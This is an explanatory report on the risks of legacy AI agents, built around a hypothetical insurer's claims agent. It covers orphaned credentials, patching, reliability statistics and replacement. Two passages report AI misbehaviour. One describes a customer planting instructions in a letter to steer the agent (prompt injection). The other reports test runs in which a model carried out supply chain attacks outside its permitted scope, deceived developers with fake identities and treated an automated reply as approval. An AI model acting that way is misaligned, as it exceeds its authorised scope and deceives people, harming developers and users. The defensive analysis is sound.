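Clerks can take over the claims an agent fails to settle only if the insurer still employs people who know how to settle them. Suppose a claim takes 45 minutes by hand and a clerk works 140 hours a month. Settling 2,000 claims a month would take about 11 clerks. If the insurer has kept two, they can settle about 370, and the backlog grows by more than 1,600 claims a month.

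Hiring people would fix the shortage of hours, but new staff would still have to learn the work. Some of the rules may now exist only in the prompt, with nobody able to explain them. The experienced clerks may also be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem among operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that people lose skills they don't use, so an operator who mostly watches a machine becomes less able to run the process by hand. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work.

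The same thing plausibly happens to claims handlers, but it isn't clear from Bainbridge's argument how quickly. How the insurer divides the work probably matters. A clerk who settles difficult claims from start to finish gets regular practice, while one who only clicks "approve" on the agent's decisions may get almost none. The insurer could have its clerks settle a small share of ordinary claims without the agent and record how long they take, which would also show how many people it would need in an emergency.

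A human fallback isn't always worth keeping. An agent that drafts newsletter headlines can stop for a week with little harm, but a family with a flooded kitchen can't wait that long for help.

Stopping the agent can also end work that nobody knew it was doing. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer record up to date for a separate renewal system. Somebody deletes the agent, and the renewal system sends a quote based on a record that nothing has updated for weeks. At the insurer, the finance department's forecast could go wrong in the same way, because clerks who took over the claims wouldn't know to write the claim summaries it depends on.

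### Whether older models keep weaknesses that newer ones have fixed

An agent pinned to an old model doesn't benefit from improvements in later ones. If a later model handles outdated notes better, the insurer's agent keeps the old weakness until someone switches it to that model. The size of this effect is hard to measure because published tests often compare models that differ in size or set-up as well as age.

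The STALE benchmark allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, scored 8.7%, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 15.7%. GPT-4o mini couldn't take in the full conversation history, so Chao and colleagues removed some of the irrelevant parts, which probably made its task easier. But it is a small, cheap model and GPT-5.4 isn't, so size may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from the newer family, scored 9.8% with the full history. It was better than GPT-4o mini at acting on a change but worse at recognising one when asked. These results are weak evidence that newer models have fixed the problem, and a newer model can be worse at some tasks.

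Better memory software made a much larger difference. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that reviews old notes whenever new information arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 68.0%, higher than any of the newer models scored without it. The researchers tested their prototype on their own benchmark, so other teams may see smaller gains. Still, the insurer shouldn't assume that a newer model would fix its agent's outdated memory, or that the problem can't be fixed with an old model.

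### What ordinary monitoring would catch

Monitoring software typically tracks failed requests, response times, costs and the volume of work. It is good at detecting an agent that has stopped, but many of the failures above leave those figures looking normal.

| What goes wrong | Would ordinary monitoring catch it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or memory is out of date | Rarely | Laboratory tests of agents' memory |
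| A tool changes its format | Usually, if the tool or a validator rejects bad calls | Laboratory tests with simulated changes |
| A tool changes its meaning | Rarely | Documented changes in ordinary software |
| Code turns an error into an answer | Only if it also logs the error | Cases in public code; laboratory tests of agents |
| A dormant part comes back into use | Sometimes, through unusual volume | Knight Capital, which didn't involve an AI agent |
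| Staff can't take over | No | Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants |

The laboratory tests show that agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do in real use. Knight's loss is well documented, but it involved conventional software that could trade far faster than the insurer's agent can settle claims. Of these risks, the loss of human skill has the weakest evidence for agents, though a company could easily test for it by switching its agent off for a day.

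To find silent failures, somebody has to compare the agent's results with the right answers. If a claims handler reworked 20 random claims from scratch each month, she would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one burst-pipe claim with the wrong excess, since these make up 15% of all claims. For a fault that affected 1% of claims, her chance would be only 18%, so rare but expensive errors need their own tests. She would also have to know that the excess is now £350, because if she took the figure from the prompt, she would approve every wrong payment.

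## Agents without owners and attacks on old software

A claims handler who reworks 20 random claims a month is looking for wrong payments. If an intruder used the agent's service account to copy customers' records, every payment could still be correct and she would find nothing. Old agents can be easy for intruders to exploit, because their credentials may keep working after the people responsible for them have left, and there may be nobody installing security fixes for the software around the model.

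### How an agent becomes orphaned

When the insurer's engineer left in 2025, the IT department closed her account, but this didn't affect the claims agent, which runs under its own service account. The agent connects to the policy database and the payment system with tokens, strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The insurer's procedure for leavers starts from a list of employees, which doesn't include the service account. If nobody took the account over, the agent lost its owner that day but kept its permission to release payments. Obsidian Security, which sells security software for online business applications, describes the same sequence and adds that nobody receives such an agent's alerts or reviews its activity.

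Giving the agent a service account was still a sensible choice. If it had run under the engineer's own login, it would have stopped when she left, and customers would have waited for their money. Engineers use service accounts so that a service can outlast any one employee, but these accounts also allow an orphaned agent to keep running.

A token is harder to revoke when several programs share it. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent whose token two other automations also use. Nobody can say which permissions belong to the agent. Revoking the token might also stop the other two automations, so a cautious administrator may leave it active.

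Orphaned agents, which have no owner, are different from unapproved and idle ones. The claims agent is approved and busy but may be orphaned. An unapproved agent is one that somebody has put to work without a security review. If a clerk at the insurer builds a small agent to summarise surveyors' reports and tells nobody in IT, the agent is unapproved, but the clerk owns it and can explain it. An idle agent is one that currently does no work, such as an approved agent for flood claims in a dry year, and it may still have an owner.

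A common way to find forgotten accounts is to list those unused for 90 days. That would flag the flood agent but miss the claims agent, which uses its account every day. A list of approved systems would miss the clerk's agent. To find orphaned agents, the insurer has to ask who is responsible for each account and check that the person still works there.

Unapproved agents probably become orphaned more easily than others. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an organisation is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally adopted. Such agents may also inherit permissions from existing tools and service accounts, so IT might see no new account to investigate. If the clerk leaves, his unapproved agent could also become orphaned.

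Credentials can keep working for years after anyone needs them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reported that 64% of the valid credentials it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If owners cancelled them at a steady rate, they cancelled about one in eight each year. The figure covers many kinds of credentials, and some may still have had a legitimate use.

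### What the Cloud Security Alliance survey shows

The best-known figures on forgotten agents come from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 65% had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

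The answers suggest that organisations take more care when introducing an agent than when retiring it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's full survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed the agents' permissions, but only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents.

Token Security, which sells software for finding agents and managing their access, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It benefits if customers find the results alarming. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, which gives some protection against bias, but they couldn't correct for any leading questions in the survey.

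The survey doesn't show how many incidents orphaned agents caused. The 65% figure covers incidents related to any AI agent, including those whose owners were watching them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists consequences including data exposure (61%) and unintended actions in business processes (41%), either of which an approved agent with an attentive owner could cause.

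The incident rate also seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which a different vendor commissioned, 47% reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. With 418 respondents, chance would normally move a figure like 65% by no more than about five percentage points, so different questions, dates or kinds of respondent more likely explain most of the gap.

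The 82% figure may partly reflect good visibility, because an organisation that searches well will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. The Alliance instead treats it as contradicting the 68% of respondents who were highly confident that they could see their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half must have claimed good visibility and also discovered an unknown agent. The survey is good evidence that agents appear without the security team's knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how many remain hidden. Many of the unknown agents may also have had owners, as the clerk's did.

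That leaves the 21% as the most useful figure for judging the risk of orphaned agents. It only measures whether organisations have a formal process, and a company with three agents might retire them all properly without one. Other figures are consistent with it but come from a similar kind of source. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI security when authorization outlives intent*, written by the login-software company Okta, says that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived credentials.

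### An old test account at Microsoft

An attack on Microsoft that involved no AI agent shows what intruders can do with forgotten access. They got in through an old test account and then used an old test application to reach senior executives' email.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft. The group, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, began by trying likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It made few attempts on each and sent them through ordinary home internet connections, which made the attack harder to spot. One password worked on an account in a test environment that Microsoft kept separate from its live systems. The account lacked multifactor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone.

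The intruders then found an old test application with extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act with permissions someone has granted it. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes.

The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. By then the intruders had copied emails and documents from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence so far that they had reached customers' environments or its AI systems.

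Like the insurer's service account, the old test application is an identity for a program, with standing permissions that don't depend on anyone being logged in. Microsoft warned that intruders who control such applications can keep their access even after losing the account they first broke into. Closing a person's account therefore isn't enough to stop them, just as it didn't stop the claims agent.

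Microsoft also said that under its current rules, a team setting up the same test environment today would have to turn on multifactor authentication, which the old environment lacked. This can easily happen when an organisation improves its standards, because systems already running don't have to go through the approval process that new ones do. After the attack, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its legacy systems immediately, even where this would disrupt existing business processes. Fear of such disruption is a common reason for leaving old systems alone.

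The case is strong evidence that forgotten access can lead to a serious breach, even at a company with a large security staff. It isn't evidence of how often this happens, and most insurers are less interesting to a foreign intelligence service than Microsoft is. Microsoft also didn't say in its explanations whether anyone still owned the account or the application. It advised other organisations to look especially hard at privileges belonging to identities that are unknown or no longer in use. For agents, that advice should also cover identities in constant use that have no owner.

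### The time between disclosure and repair

An intruder can sometimes get in without a password by exploiting a flaw in outdated software. The code that connects the insurer's model to its tools relies on dependencies, which are software packages that other people wrote. Suppose a researcher finds a security flaw in one of them and the package's maintainers publish a patch. Until the insurer learns about the patch, tests it and installs it, its copy still contains a flaw that anyone can read about.

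The patch itself helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Developers usually give users time to update before publishing the details of a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But an open-source project may publish the corrected code before it releases a new version. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* describes a Firefox fix that was public 18 days before the release that contained it.

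Working out an attack from a patch used to take days or weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do it in hours. Some models already available to the public could do it too, though less reliably. Organisations can't easily patch faster in response. As Axios noted in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), they often need to test a patch first to make sure it doesn't crash anything, and many patches require them to take a system out of service.

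The effect of faster attack development depends on how well an organisation maintains its software. Suppose the insurer installs patches 30 days after publication. It is exposed for nine days if attackers need 21 days to develop an attack, but for almost the whole month if they need only a few hours. A system that nobody updates stays exposed indefinitely either way, and faster attacks only start that exposure about three weeks sooner. The greater risk to abandoned systems is probably that attacks are becoming cheaper and require less skill, which could make small organisations worth attacking.

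In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help once it had access to the network. The test networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff defended them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. An orphaned agent may run in conditions closer to those of the test networks, at least if nobody reads the alerts.

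#### More flaws than people can fix

AI is also finding long-standing flaws in old software. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Maintainers can fix such flaws once they are found, but someone has to do that work.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. The proportion of real flaws with a patch may be higher, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and many reports may have been recent. Users may have removed fewer than 629 of the flaws from their systems, because a patch has no effect until somebody installs it. Maintainers hadn't responded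 to 1,452 of the reports, and some of the projects may no longer have anyone who could.

These figures come mainly from a company that sells the model. Schneier (2026) said in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. He also disputed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But he and Anthropic agreed that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

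More known flaws don't necessarily mean many more attacks. *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them* (Joos, 2026) describes a count by the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic's project accounted for 126 published flaws and one confirmed attack. However, among all flaws that attackers used, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

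A 1.3% risk per flaw adds up on a neglected system. If the claims agent's outdated packages contained 50 published flaws, each with an independent 1.3% chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one of them somewhere would be about 48%. The chance of an attack on the insurer itself would be much lower. The true rate per flaw is probably above 1.3%, because investigators can't confirm attacks that nobody notices.

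The low rate is a good reason to fix the most dangerous flaws first. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it is in an exposed system and attackers already exploit it, can automate the attack and can use it to take full control. The order shows how little time a team might have, though it doesn't bind the insurer. A team that can't confidently change a component will struggle to patch it in three days, even when a free patch is already available.

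### Whether isolation makes old systems safe

If an organisation can't update an old system, it is often a good idea to isolate it by cutting its connections to the internet and to other systems. The AI Security Institute's conclusion was about attackers who already had access to the network, and isolation makes that access harder to get. Tenable, which sells software for managing security flaws, applied CISA's new rules to a large set of known flaws. It found that taking a system off the public internet could move 76.7% of them from the short deadlines to the group that agencies may defer. That figure indicates how much weight CISA gives to exposure, but it doesn't measure how many attacks isolation would prevent.

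Some components remain almost as useful when an organisation isolates them. For example, an open-weight model that summarises old reports from surveyors could run on a machine with no outside connection. An attacker would then need another way to reach it, such as an infected file that an employee copies onto the machine.

The claims agent is different because it does its work through connections. Cutting any of them makes it safer but also stops it from doing part of its job.

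| Connection | What cutting it would prevent | What the agent could no longer do | A less drastic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' letters | Hostile text reaching the model | Receive claims | Accept letters only from existing policyholders |
| Policy database | Theft of records through the agent | Check what a policy covers | Allow access only to the policy for the current claim |
| Payment tool | Fraudulent payments through the agent | Pay customers | Set a daily limit and have a clerk approve unusual payments |
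| Hosted model | Data leaving through that connection | Anything at all | Allow the agent to contact only that outside service |

The less drastic limits can still greatly reduce the damage. Suppose the service account can read all 200,000 of the insurer's policies. If each claim unlocked only the policy it concerned, the agent's software would be just as vulnerable, but an intruder who went unnoticed for a month would see only about 2,000 policies, or 1% of the total.

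Network limits can't stop hostile text that arrives by a permitted route. Since the model receives letters and instructions together, a dishonest customer could write a sentence that looks like an instruction to approve the claim, a technique known as prompt injection. The insurer can't block letters from customers without closing the service. A check in the payment tool would limit the loss even if the model followed the false instruction.

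Isolation can also be less complete than it seems. Microsoft's test environment was separate from its corporate systems, but the old test application had access to both. The insurer might cut its agent off from the internet and forget that the finance department's spreadsheet reads the memory store every month. Somebody has to know about every exception to keep a system isolated, and nobody has that job when the system is orphaned.

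An isolated system is also harder to update because it can't download patches. Its known flaws accumulate, and an employee who reconnects it to fetch one file exposes all of them. Isolation therefore works best temporarily, or for a component that will never need to be connected again.

Help Net Security recommends also limiting the damage by giving agents short-lived credentials that each cover a single action, because a stolen one quickly becomes useless. An orphaned agent that is still running can usually request new credentials, so the insurer could require a named employee to renew the agent's right to request them every 90 days. An agent without an owner would then lose its access within three months, so the insurer would need a warning several weeks beforehand to find either a new owner or enough clerks to settle the claims.

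## Whether a long record of working shows that a system is safe

Finding a new owner for the claims agent takes effort, and so does patching its software. A manager at the insurer might object that the agent has settled claims since early 2024 without a disaster, so the safest course is to leave it alone. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has run for a long time without a serious failure.
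2. If it had failed, somebody would have noticed.
3. It will face much the same conditions in future.
4. A replacement would bring failures that nobody can foresee.

All four can be true, and then the manager is right.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the insurer has full records of the agent's last 10,000 claims, about five months' work, and knows of no serious error in them. The error rate could still be above zero. If each claim independently has a small chance p of a serious error, the chance that n claims are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

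Under the rule of three, if n independent cases produce no failures, 3/n is an upper 95% limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

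For 10,000 claims the limit is 0.03%. The agent settles 24,000 claims a year, so the record is compatible with up to about seven serious errors a year. If a larger insurer buys the company and has the agent settle all its own small claims, 200,000 a year, the same record is compatible with up to 60. That is an upper limit, but 20 errors a year wouldn't be surprising, because an agent with that error rate would still have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 claims without one.

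The limit for unusual claims can be much higher than the overall limit. If only 40 of the 10,000 claims involved subsidence, the limit for subsidence claims is 3/40, or 7.5%. A part that never ran has no record at all. Knight Capital's nine years without trouble from Power Peg were no evidence that the code was safe to run, because Knight wasn't using it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by asking how confident a person should be in a program's future after seeing it run without failure. For somebody with no other knowledge of the program, the chance that it survives a further period t after a clean period t₀ is:

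t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. Counting claims instead of hours, such a person should therefore expect a 50% chance of at least one serious error in the agent's next 10,000 claims. At 200,000 claims a year, the chance of a year without a serious error would be 10,000/210,000, or about 5%.

Most people know something about a system besides its record, and Littlewood and Strigini's method allows for that. A programmer who has read the insurer's short policy look-up function has good reason to trust it before counting any successes. Nobody can read the model's weights in the same way, so the insurer must rely more on the record when judging the model. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a short record adds little support to a strong claim. In one of their examples, a person who wanted to claim a median of a million hours before the next failure, after only a thousand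 hours of testing, essentially had to believe the claim before the testing began.

Systems such as aircraft controls have usually been required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. An insurer can tolerate far more errors than that, so a record of realistic length can be enough to show that its system is safe.

| Highest error rate the insurer would accept | Clean claims needed | Time at 2,000 claims a month | Time if people notice only one error in five |
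|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 months | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 years | 625 years |

Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence the team can collect and how much testing it can do.

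### Whether anyone would have noticed

The figure of 60 errors assumes that somebody would have noticed every serious error in the 10,000 claims, which is unlikely because some failures are silent. If people notice only one error in five, the 0.03% limit applies only to noticed errors, and the limit on all errors is five times as high. The larger insurer could then have up to 300 serious errors a year.

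If one error in five is noticed, 10,000 claims provide as much evidence as 2,000 perfectly checked claims. A claims handler who reworks 20 claims a month would need more than eight years to check 2,000. The long record is therefore still useful, but only if the insurer knows roughly how many errors would go unnoticed.

It could estimate the share of errors the clerks catch by slipping 50 deliberately wrong settlements into their usual checks, before any money goes out. If the clerks caught 10, the best estimate would be 20%, but with so small a test the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Using 10% would raise the limit to 600 errors a year.

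That would be too pessimistic, because it assumes bad luck both in the clean record and in the test of the clerks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticises the rule of three because combining its limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. The 300 is a more sensible working figure, as long as the insurer remembers that it depends on a rough estimate.

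Faster computers haven't removed this difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that simulation had made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts about the test itself then become more important, such as whether its method for telling right results from wrong ones can be trusted. The insurer could run a million old claims through a copy of the agent overnight, but the results would prove little if the checking program still used the old £250 excess.

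### Whether the future will resemble the past

Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can fail often at one site and rarely at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from measurements made in another.

The larger insurer's plan has this problem. Its policies might have different exclusions, and its customers might write about kinds of property the agent has never dealt with, such as holiday homes or farm buildings. If 5% of the new claims were of unfamiliar kinds, the agent would handle 10,000 claims a year that its record doesn't cover. Even the limit of 300 errors holds only if the new claims are like the old ones.

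Safety engineers call the formal version of the argument from past operation "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer rely on a component's history if it meets three conditions. Broadly, the component must have a clearly limited function, the history must concern the same configuration in sufficiently similar conditions, and there must be enough documented use to show that dangerous design faults are unlikely. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing but includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

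The policy look-up could meet conditions like these because it does one small job and its code hasn't changed. The claims agent as a whole would be less likely to meet them, because it has to interpret whatever customers write and its configuration changes whenever it saves a note in its memory store. An agent that calls its model through an alias would be less likely still, since the supplier could replace the model during the period the record covers.

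Neglect helps in one respect, because evidence from past use is stronger when the prompt hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Every edit to the prompt therefore weakens the earlier evidence. Nobody at the insurer dares to edit the prompt, so its 10,000 claims were at least all processed with the same 300 lines.

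#### Attackers don't repeat the past

A record of no break-ins is particularly weak evidence of safety, because attackers choose their targets and their abilities change. The AI Security Institute's earlier tests used weakly defended networks, but it later built a much harder simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and deliberately left no route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the Institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

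Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test's limits. The Institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the Centre recommended taking legacy systems offline if staff can't effectively scan, patch or monitor them.

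So the insurer can't treat two years without a break-in as 24 independent monthly trials and conclude that the risk is at most 3/24 a month. The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, but an attack that was too difficult or expensive in 2024 may be feasible now.

### Whether a replacement would be worse

Old software can have an advantage over new software. Littlewood and Strigini explained that the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers tend to remove them first. After years of repairs, most of the remaining faults rarely cause trouble, whereas a replacement starts with its frequent faults still in place. In data they cited on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

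An old system has this advantage only if somebody has repaired it. If the insurer's agent has overpaid the same kind of claim since 2024 and nobody has noticed, its age hasn't made it safer.

#### TSB's migration

The British bank TSB shows how badly a replacement can go. After separating from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, TSB kept using Lloyds's computer platform, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes as stable and resilient. TSB's contract allowed it to keep using the platform until 2024, but the Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid in 2015, wanted TSB to move to a version of its own platform, Proteo.

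TSB moved its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but there were failures in online, mobile and telephone banking, and problems at all 550 branches. The Bank of England says normal business didn't resume until December. TSB paid £32.7 million to customers who had suffered harm, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. Finextra, a trade publication, puts the cost of repairs and compensation at £366 million.

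TSB's migration is a very strong example for managers who want to leave an old system alone. The bank gave up a platform that worked, and it couldn't go back once the data had moved. The case also helps explain why the argument appeals to managers. According to the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority personally fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £116,600 before a 30% discount for settling. Someone who leaves an old system running usually faces no such blame unless it fails.

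But TSB also cited past operation. Proteo was "proven in Spain", and Sabadell had already moved several banks onto it. The British version, however, needed extensive changes, new data centres and many British subcontractors, whom Sabadell's IT company had no experience of managing. Proteo's record in Spain was therefore weak evidence that the British version would work.

Littlewood and Strigini considered the argument that a system is safe because it has always worked. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful bank migrations, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate is too optimistic when the next migration differs from the earlier ones.

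TSB made the risk worse by testing only one of the new platform's two data centres, which were meant to run together. It accepted the proposal to do this in the weeks before the move. The people who made the decision didn't see it as a risk, so they didn't refer it to the bank's senior committees. Online and mobile sessions later failed because of errors in how the two centres worked together, and testing both might have revealed some of those errors. TSB also later acknowledged that it had set its original 2017 deadline "based on very little information".

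The case is therefore strong evidence against replacing a working system in one irreversible step without realistic tests, but much weaker evidence against replacement in general. This is because regulators don't publish long notices about successful migrations, and TSB would have had to leave the Lloyds platform by 2024 anyway.

#### Newer models can behave worse

A newer model may be less safe than the one it replaces. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations, reported by the AI Security Institute in September 2026, in which models carried out a security test with a limited scope. In a supply chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6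 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5.

Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. It still sometimes completed attacks after the Institute rewrote the instructions to clarify the permitted scope. It often asked permission first, which neither older model did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

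The Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block this activity, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The difference between the models may also be partly due to skill, because only a quite capable model can complete such an attack, though that would do little to reassure an organisation choosing between them.

OpenAI says that, overall, Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison, though its result is compatible with the Institute's. A model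 can improve on ordinary tasks and get worse on a particular kind of security test.

Neither result shows how the two models would compare at settling insurance claims, so the insurer would have to test that itself. If a new model settled 500 test claims without a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of serious errors at 0.6%, 20 times the old model's 0.03%. The new model would look much worse only because the insurer had tested it less. Running both models on the same claims would be fairer.

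### What Chesterton's fence justifies

People who want to leave an old system alone often appeal to Chesterton's fence. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton argued that the reformer should first find out what the fence is for, and might then be allowed to remove it.

The principle is good advice for the garden-shed rule in the insurer's prompt. Not knowing a reason for the rule is poor evidence that there isn't one, especially when a team has lost the knowledge behind its design.

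But Chesterton asked people to find out why a fence was there before removing it, and his principle doesn't favour keeping the fence once the reason has gone. He also assumed that somebody put the fence there for a purpose. That assumption is reasonable for a line that an engineer wrote, but less so for a skill file that an agent has patched after every failure, or a test tool that nobody remembered to disconnect.

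The decision is harder when nobody can find out why a rule was added. Taken literally, the principle would then protect the rule forever, and the parts of a system that people understand least would be the hardest to remove. It makes more sense to search longer when removing the rule could do more harm. A day spent on old emails and a trial in a test copy might be enough for the shed rule, while a rule that stops duplicate payments would justify a longer search.

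The fence analogy also understates the risk of doing nothing, because a fence across a quiet road mostly stands there, while an old agent keeps making payments and holding credentials. The insurer needs a reason to keep the agent running as well as a reason to stop it.

### When the argument holds

A long record of working is the strongest evidence of safety when a component does one well-defined job thousands of times, in steady conditions, and its mistakes are soon noticed. For example, if the policy look-up has returned the right policy for two years and nobody plans to change its database, rewriting it would add risk for little benefit.

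For the claims agent, the argument works for only some dangers. The record is useful for judging the risk of wrong payments, particularly because the agent can't release more than £2,000 at a time. At the present volume, seven overpayments a year would cost at most about £14,000, or about £72,000 if people notice only one error in five. The insurer might reasonably accept either figure. It would have to consider wrongly refused claims separately, because a family left with a ruined kitchen can lose far more than £2,000.

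Limits of this kind reduce how much reliability the record has to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the system around a critical program so that safety doesn't depend on the program being nearly perfect. At the time, British guidelines for nuclear power stations didn't let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so achieving a lower failure rate required separate protection. A daily cap on payments would serve the same purpose for the insurer.

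The record is of little use for judging the risk of data theft, because attackers' abilities have changed and one intruder could copy thousands of customers' details at once. It is also of little use for rare claims and for tools the agent has hardly ever called. A manager who is right to leave the payment rules alone could therefore be wrong to leave the service account and the outdated packages unchanged.

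The larger insurer can't rely on the argument for its own 200,000 claims, because sending the agent eight times as much work under different policies wouldn't be leaving it alone.

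## Choosing to retire, patch, replace or preserve

If the larger insurer can't leave the claims agent alone, it could retire, patch, isolate or replace it. Owners can make these choices for single components as well as whole agents, and can combine them. For example, the insurer might patch the outdated packages this week, disconnect the rejected damage-estimate tool next month and replace the prompt within a year.

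| Option | What the owner does | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire | Withdraws the component from service | Parts that nobody needs | Unknown users may lose something they rely on |
| Patch | Makes a small change to fix a known fault | A security flaw with a published fix | Repeated patches can make the design harder to change |
| Isolate | Leaves the component alone but limits its connections and powers | A useful part that nobody can safely change | The component is still legacy |
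| Replace | Gives the same work to a new component | Important work that the old part does badly or dangerously | High cost and new faults |
| Preserve | Keeps a retired component, or records of it, to examine or run later | Parts whose past decisions somebody may question | The copy needs storage and upkeep |

Preservation accompanies retirement or replacement, since a stored copy doesn't settle any claims.

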